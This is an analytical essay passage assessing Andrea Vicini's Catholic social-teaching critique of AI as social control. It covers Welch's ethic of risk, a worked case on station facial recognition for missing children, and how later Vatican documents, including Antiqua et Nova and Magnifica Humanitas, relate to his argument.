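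These principles are hard to reconcile with Welch's ethic. Catholic social teaching assumes that all human beings share a nature and can recognize some moral truths by reason. Welch rejects a shared reason or human essence as the basis of ethics, because dominant groups have often defined reason in ways that excluded others. Gunzenhauser compares her idea of dignity to cultural relativism, which the Church opposes. Vicini can still combine the two if he uses Welch's ethic to explain how to act and Catholic teaching to explain why people matter. He could also accept her warning that those who claim to speak for everyone should listen to the people they have left out, which applies to the Church as well as to technology companies.

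### The place of virtue

Virtue does not appear in Vicini's keywords, his published thesis or the journal's summary, so there is no good reason to credit him with a virtue theory. It is a common theme in Catholic ethics, however. John Paul II called solidarity a virtue, and Catholic moralists traditionally hold that applying general principles takes prudence, or practical wisdom.

Welch was wary of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's influential account of virtue. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued that modern moral debate had broken down because people no longer shared a moral framework. Welch answered that ideas of virtue vary between cultures, and that the greater danger lies in communities that cannot accept criticism of their aims. Her example was Aristotle, who defended slavery while writing about the good life. Someone could accept her criticism and still value courage or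 patience, both of which her own ethic seems to need.

### A hard case

Suppose a city is considering face matching to find missing children. This case is harder than most police uses of the technology because almost everyone supports the aim. Investigators could compare a missing child's photograph with recordings from places where the child might have been, or cameras in every station could scan all passengers, all day, for any child on a list.

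Facial recognition is less accurate on children than on adults, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Facial Recognition & Canadian Youth*. If the stations scan 200,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches 0.01% of them, police will receive about 200 false alerts in ten days. If one missing child passes the cameras in that time, police will have to check all 200 for one chance to find that child. At the much lower rate that London's police reported for their live cameras, they would receive about seven false alerts, but the city could not assume that rate would hold for a list of children.

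A correct match can also do harm. Some missing children have run away from violence at home, and some are with a parent who has fled an abusive partner. If officers simply return a child to whoever reported the disappearance, more accurate software will make this harm more likely.

The principles of dignity, solidarity and the common good all give the city strong reasons to search for a missing child and to spend money on the search. They also support having a trained person check each match and listen to the child before deciding what to do. Each rules out selling the images or quietly adding protesters to the list.

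The principles of Catholic social teaching conflict over the station cameras. Solidarity with a desperate family favours using every useful method, while respect for passengers' dignity and freedom counts against treating all of them as possible matches. The option for the poor supports both sides, because poor families cannot pay for a private search but their neighbourhoods may get the most cameras and police visits. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Facial recognition in cultural events* asks whose safety such systems put first and whose freedoms they curtail. Subsidiarity favours decisions by local people who know the families, although a small police department may need national experts to test the software. The dignity of work has little bearing on the case, except for station staff, whom the cameras would scan on every shift.

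The principles do not determine how many false alerts are acceptable, how many days the city may keep recordings, or what to do if the narrower search fails and a child is still missing after a week.

An ethic of risk would mainly affect how the city decides. Because no number of cameras will find every child, officials who argue, as they often do, that saving one child justifies any harm could always justify adding more. Welch would want the council to hear from families of missing children, former runaways and residents whom police already watch closely, and to accept that any decision may turn out badly.

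On balance, the principles favour the narrower search, with a court's permission for each case and a public record of matches and mistakes. A city with very accurate software and strong courts could still reasonably prefer constant scanning.

### Objections and replies

Supporters and opponents of the station cameras could endorse all six principles, which suggests that the principles are too general to settle policy. Church documents on AI have drawn a similar complaint. Santa Clara University's *Antiqua et Nova*, a review of the 2025 Vatican document of the same name, praises the document's clear treatment of topics such as work and healthcare but says it lacks a political perspective and does not discuss how to move from ethics to design.

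Defenders of these principles can answer that constitutional rights are just as general, and that judges and legislators make them specific over time. The principles also rule out some policies. A strict utilitarian would accept harsher sentences for young men with little education if this prevented enough crime, but someone who believes in equal dignity would refuse. Critics are right, however, that Vicini cannot choose an error rate or design an appeals process from the principles alone, without law, statistics and local knowledge.

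An ethic of risk may also excuse people who put others in danger. An executive could release a badly tested product and praise the courage to act without certainty. Welch does not mean this, because the people in her account risk their own security for those who have less. Yet activists can also impose risks on others. If campaigners persuade a city to switch off its cameras, police may then fail to find a missing child. Birden acknowledges that work for justice can cause unforeseen harm.

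An ethic of risk therefore needs a rule about who may expose whom to danger. STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers, discusses the work of the philosophers Ross and Athanassoulis, who object that adding up probable gains and losses can allow the burdens of risk to be shared unfairly. They also point out that a reckless person remains responsible even if, by luck, nothing goes wrong. Catholic social teaching can supply part of the rule. Under the option for the poor, those who are already worst off should not bear most of the danger, and under subsidiarity they should have a say in the decision. These additions make the objection much weaker, although the city would still have to choose between risks to passengers and risks to missing children.

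Many people will reject the theological premises. A citizen who does not believe in God has no reason to accept that human beings bear God's image, and a government of people with many beliefs should not base its laws on that claim. Laracy, Kirova and colleagues reply that Catholic social teaching has philosophical as well as theological foundations. Secular documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 also rely on human dignity. Welch, whom Gunzenhauser describes as an agnostic theologian, offers an ethic that is even easier for non-believers to accept. She bases her hope on a "beloved community" of people who care for one another, and according to Birden she sees no need to treat God as the source of what is divine in it.

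If secular reasons are enough, however, theology's contribution is less clear. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* describes public theology as conceived in the church, examined in universities and offered to the wider world for the common good. On that model, Vicini can explain to fellow Catholics why their faith gives them a reason to care about face databases, and offer everyone else arguments they can judge without sharing that faith. Faith may also motivate some people to persist in a campaign they expect to lose, but their motivation gives an unbelieving city councillor no further reason to vote against the cameras.

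## How the essay was received and what Church teaching has said since

Web searches for the title of Vicini's essay turn up no citations, reviews or rebuttals, so it is hard to tell whether its argument has persuaded anyone, inside the Church or outside it. Such searches miss many footnotes, and a citation index might list some, but there is no basis for calling the essay influential. The lack of known responses doesn't show that the essay is weak, since few Catholic theologians were writing about AI in 2022.

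The closest thing to a discussion of the essay is *Epilogue on AI and Moral Theology* (Green, 2022), an 18-page piece by one of the special issue's editors. According to the Journal of Moral Theology, it draws the issue's ideas together and highlights the authors' contributions, presumably including Vicini's. An editor's survey of his own volume is not an independent test of its arguments. When the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics announced the issue in May 2022, it listed marginalization, autonomous weapons, bias and robot personhood as examples of its topics, but did not mention social control.

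### Two books from Vicini's own circle

Vicini continued to study AI with many of the same colleagues. The Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture had invited a group of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists to meet in March 2020, and the pandemic moved their meetings online. Their work led to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Centre's AI Research Group. Ten of the eleven scholars in the special issue's group conversation, including Vicini, helped write it. The eleventh, Levi Checketts, joined some of the earlier discussions.

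The book covers all three of Vicini's examples. Its sections on politics, war and work cite Herzfeld's and Slattery's essays from the special issue, but not his. A citation would have shown little about his wider influence anyway, because he helped write the book. Any similarities between the book and his essay may come from years of shared meetings, and ideas could have passed in either direction.

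The phrase "social control" appears in the book's section on healthcare, Vicini's original field. The authors write that patients' rights should not give way to companies' commercial interests or to governments' interest in surveillance and social control. Their footnote cites an article on AI in surgery that Green co-wrote. They also cite Foucault's criticism of the medical surveillance of families and children in *The Birth of the Clinic*.

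The authors share Vicini's concern about the justice system but handle some of the evidence loosely. They write that COMPAS gave Black people false high-risk scores more than twice as often as white people, although ProPublica's figures were 45% and 23%, which is slightly less than double. In a note, they take the company's objections as confirmation that complex algorithms are hard to keep unbiased, but the dispute over definitions of fairness would have arisen with a very simple formula too.

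Their argument about "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, is more original. They ask whether citizens should prefer algorithmic government if it were fairer and more efficient than government by people. Their answer starts with an example from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in which a company closes its plant and puts half a city out of work without consulting anyone. The residents scoff at talk of compensation, because part of their complaint is that they had no say. The authors add Aristotle's claim that human beings have a natural power to debate what is just. A government that merely told citizens what its algorithms had decided would leave them no use for that power, so it would be dehumanizing even if its decisions were good.

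This argument, like the republican objection to unchecked power, applies even to accurate systems, but not to every use of algorithms. If a legislature debates a risk assessment tool, adopts it by vote and can withdraw it, citizens have used their power to deliberate. The argument is strongest when a police department buys software without telling the public, or an employer introduces a rating system that staff cannot question.

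Vicini's keywords include an ethic of control, while the book relies on Pope Francis's idea of a "technocratic paradigm", a way of thinking that treats people and nature as material to manage efficiently. The book describes this paradigm as seeking to dominate, control, reduce risk and extract value for small, powerful groups. This is close to what Welch criticized, although her work came out of Cold War politics and Francis's out of concern for the environment. Both ideas had already come up at the Duquesne University symposium on biometrics in November 2021. According to AI & Faith's *Greffenstette Center Conference on Policies, Theologies, and Ethics of Biometric Technology*, Vicini explained how Catholic social teaching could help in debates about facial recognition. Brianne Jacobs, on the same panel, used the technocratic paradigm to question whether people should trust companies like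 Google with sensitive personal information.

The book is more practical about work. Its authors warn that a worker can become "merely the hands of an algorithm" with no room for judgement, and they point to trade unions as a remedy. The Second Vatican Council counted the freedom to found unions among basic human rights. The authors note that online work makes organizing harder because colleagues may never meet or may work different shifts, though social media can help them find one another. A union would also give people who follow an ethic of risk a lasting way to act together.

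Vicini also contributed to *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the second book by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture. In the preface, Bishop Paul Tighe writes that AI reduces human freedom through manipulative nudging, algorithmic governance, the loss of skills and the quickening pace of life, and he links these problems to a paradigm "focused on efficiency and control". Only algorithmic governance closely matches Vicini's examples from 2022. The other problems mostly affect people who use AI, such as a student who never learns to write an essay or a traveller who can no longer read a map.

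Tighe also distinguishes between "freedom from" interference and "freedom for" pursuing the good, and considers the first inadequate without the second. This is a sensible reply to companies that promise to save people time, since free hours are worth little to someone with no friends or purpose. It is less helpful to the people in Vicini's essay, because a man whom police have arrested over a false face match needs freedom from interference before anything else.

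### *Antiqua et Nova* on surveillance, work and power

Neither book is official Church teaching, but the Vatican published an official teaching text, *Antiqua et Nova*, on 28 January 2025. Two Vatican departments wrote this note on artificial and human intelligence, and Pope Francis approved it. Much of the note explains how human intelligence differs from AI, a question outside Vicini's three examples. Later parts deal with surveillance, work and the power of technology companies.

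The Vatican takes a position on surveillance similar to Vicini's thesis. It accepts that AI has proper uses, and condemns surveillance that exploits people, restricts their freedom or benefits a few at the expense of the many. It also wants regulators to watch for overreach, a practical step absent from Vicini's published thesis. Since every arrest restricts someone's freedom, the Vatican presumably condemns only unjust restrictions, and a city considering cameras in its stations would have to decide which restrictions are unjust.

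The Vatican also urges caution about letting algorithms judge people on their past behaviour, because the data may reflect prejudice and because people can change. Francis had applied this point to the justice system in a June 2024 address to the G7 leaders, using the example of software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. He said such a program may use a prisoner's ethnic origin, education or credit rating, and cannot allow for the human capacity to surprise. His example matches the second of Vicini's three subjects almost exactly. However, any decision about home confinement involves a forecast, so Francis's point supports giving the prisoner a hearing more than banning forecasts.

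The note warns that employers often make people adapt to the speed of machines, and that AI can reduce workers' skills and put them under automated surveillance. Vicini also uses the workplace as an example of social control. The Vatican gives more attention than his abstract does to who owns the technology, and finds serious ethical problems in a few companies' control over the main AI applications.

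The Vatican's note warns of "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive", a phrase especially close to Vicini's "forms of social control". The phrase comes from *Fratelli Tutti*, an encyclical that Francis issued in 2020, so it predates Vicini's essay and cannot show that he influenced the Vatican. He may have had the encyclical in mind, or he may have taken the idea of control from Foucault and Welch.

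Catta (2025), in *The Revolution of AI*, reads the note as also holding three groups responsible for an AI system: those who build it, those who set its objectives and those who use it. Catta concludes that a person who decides with the help of AI must keep full responsibility for the decision. In the arrest of Robert Williams, the three groups would be the software's makers, the officials who chose how police could use it, and the officers who relied on the match. Holding them all responsible would stop each of them from blaming the computer, but it would not settle how to divide the blame or ensure that the decision itself was fair.

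### Politics and global rules

Alexander Filipović, a Catholic social ethicist, criticizes the Vatican note for lacking a political perspective. In Santa Clara University's *Antiqua et nova anthropology and social ethics for our technological future*, he acknowledges that the note calls for ways to govern AI at every level of society, in line with subsidiarity. But he regrets, for example, that it leaves out the debate about global regulation, even in the section on warfare, where national rules are plainly not enough.

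Catta provides material for defending the note, which calls for regulatory frameworks that keep all legal entities accountable for their use of AI, and for careful regulation of AI-generated fake media. Francis went further in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, where he asked for a "binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. He also told the G7 leaders that politics is necessary. Filipović's criticism therefore applies to the note but not to Francis's teaching as a whole. The treaty proposal still leaves most of the political work undone, because it does not settle who would inspect the systems or what would happen to a country that refused to sign.

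Only part of this criticism applies to Vicini. He hardly ignores politics, since he writes about police, courts and employers, who all exercise power over other people, and about biopolitics, which is a political concept. His title and keywords put power first, whereas the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* begins with the nature of intelligence and discusses power later.

None of Vicini's keywords refers to law, treaties or regulators, and his abstract opens with three examples that national or local authorities usually govern. This national and local focus is reasonable for bail decisions, which courts make under their own country's law. It works less well for facial recognition, because a company can collect photographs in one country, train its software in a second and sell it to the police of a third. Residents of the first country could win a local ban and still have their faces in the database.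 An ethic of risk gives them a reason to keep campaigning, but they would also need allies abroad and international rules.

### *Magnifica Humanitas* and Vicini's response

Pope Leo XIV made AI a priority from the start. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had answered the first industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum*. He said AI posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labor". His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI and human dignity. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it in person ten days later with theologians, scholars and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. As an encyclical, it carries more authority than *Antiqua et Nova*.

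Boston College asked faculty and staff to comment on the 235-page text. Michael McCarthy, who leads its school of theology and ministry, was most struck by "how little there is about AI as such". In his reading, Leo is mainly concerned with how new technologies can weaken people's ability to build a society around the common good. Sam Ransbotham, a professor of business analytics, echoed the pope's warning that AI must not stay in the hands of a few. He added that companies which agree on safety principles still face commercial pressure to break them, so he wanted to stop the race between companies rather than the technology.

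Vicini's comment is also favourable. He credits Leo with critically assessing the risk that people will develop and use AI in ways that increase inequality and injustice. He contrasts a "culture of power" with the "civilization of love" that Leo wants to build, which would reject war, end trafficking, protect the environment and promote the dignity of work. One principle he finds in the encyclical is the universal destination of goods, the Catholic teaching that God meant the earth's resources for everyone, so private ownership has limits. Applied to AI, this principle could support wider access to the data and computing power that a few companies now own.

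Like Vicini in 2022, Leo holds that AI can strengthen those who already have power and that work deserves protection. His encyclical covers more subjects, including war, slavery and the environment. He also warns against replacing human relationships with artificial ones and against trusting AI as an "electronic seer", dangers that became much more familiar after ChatGPT. The Boston College comments don't mention facial recognition, policing or courts, so they don't show that Leo agrees with Vicini about those cases.

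Vicini also points out that Pope Leo confesses the Church's troubled history with slavery, abuse and colonial power and asks pardon for it. The apology partly addresses Welch's warning about those who claim to speak for everyone, and makes it easier for Vicini to use her ethic alongside Church teaching.

At the Duquesne symposium in 2021, Vicini had to explain why Catholic social teaching was relevant to facial recognition, but by 2026 he could cite a papal encyclical on AI. The technology's uses have also changed. According to AI & Faith, the benefits discussed at the symposium included identifying and locating immigrants who had trouble getting proper papers. US immigration officers now use face recognition apps to track people.

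Vicini sounds more hopeful in 2026 than in his thesis of 2022. He describes AI as a tool and thinks the challenges it brings could become "a further opportunity to foster social justice". He does not mention social control, biopower or the ethic of risk, but he was summarizing a pope's letter in two paragraphs, so the omission does not show that he has given up any of these ideas.
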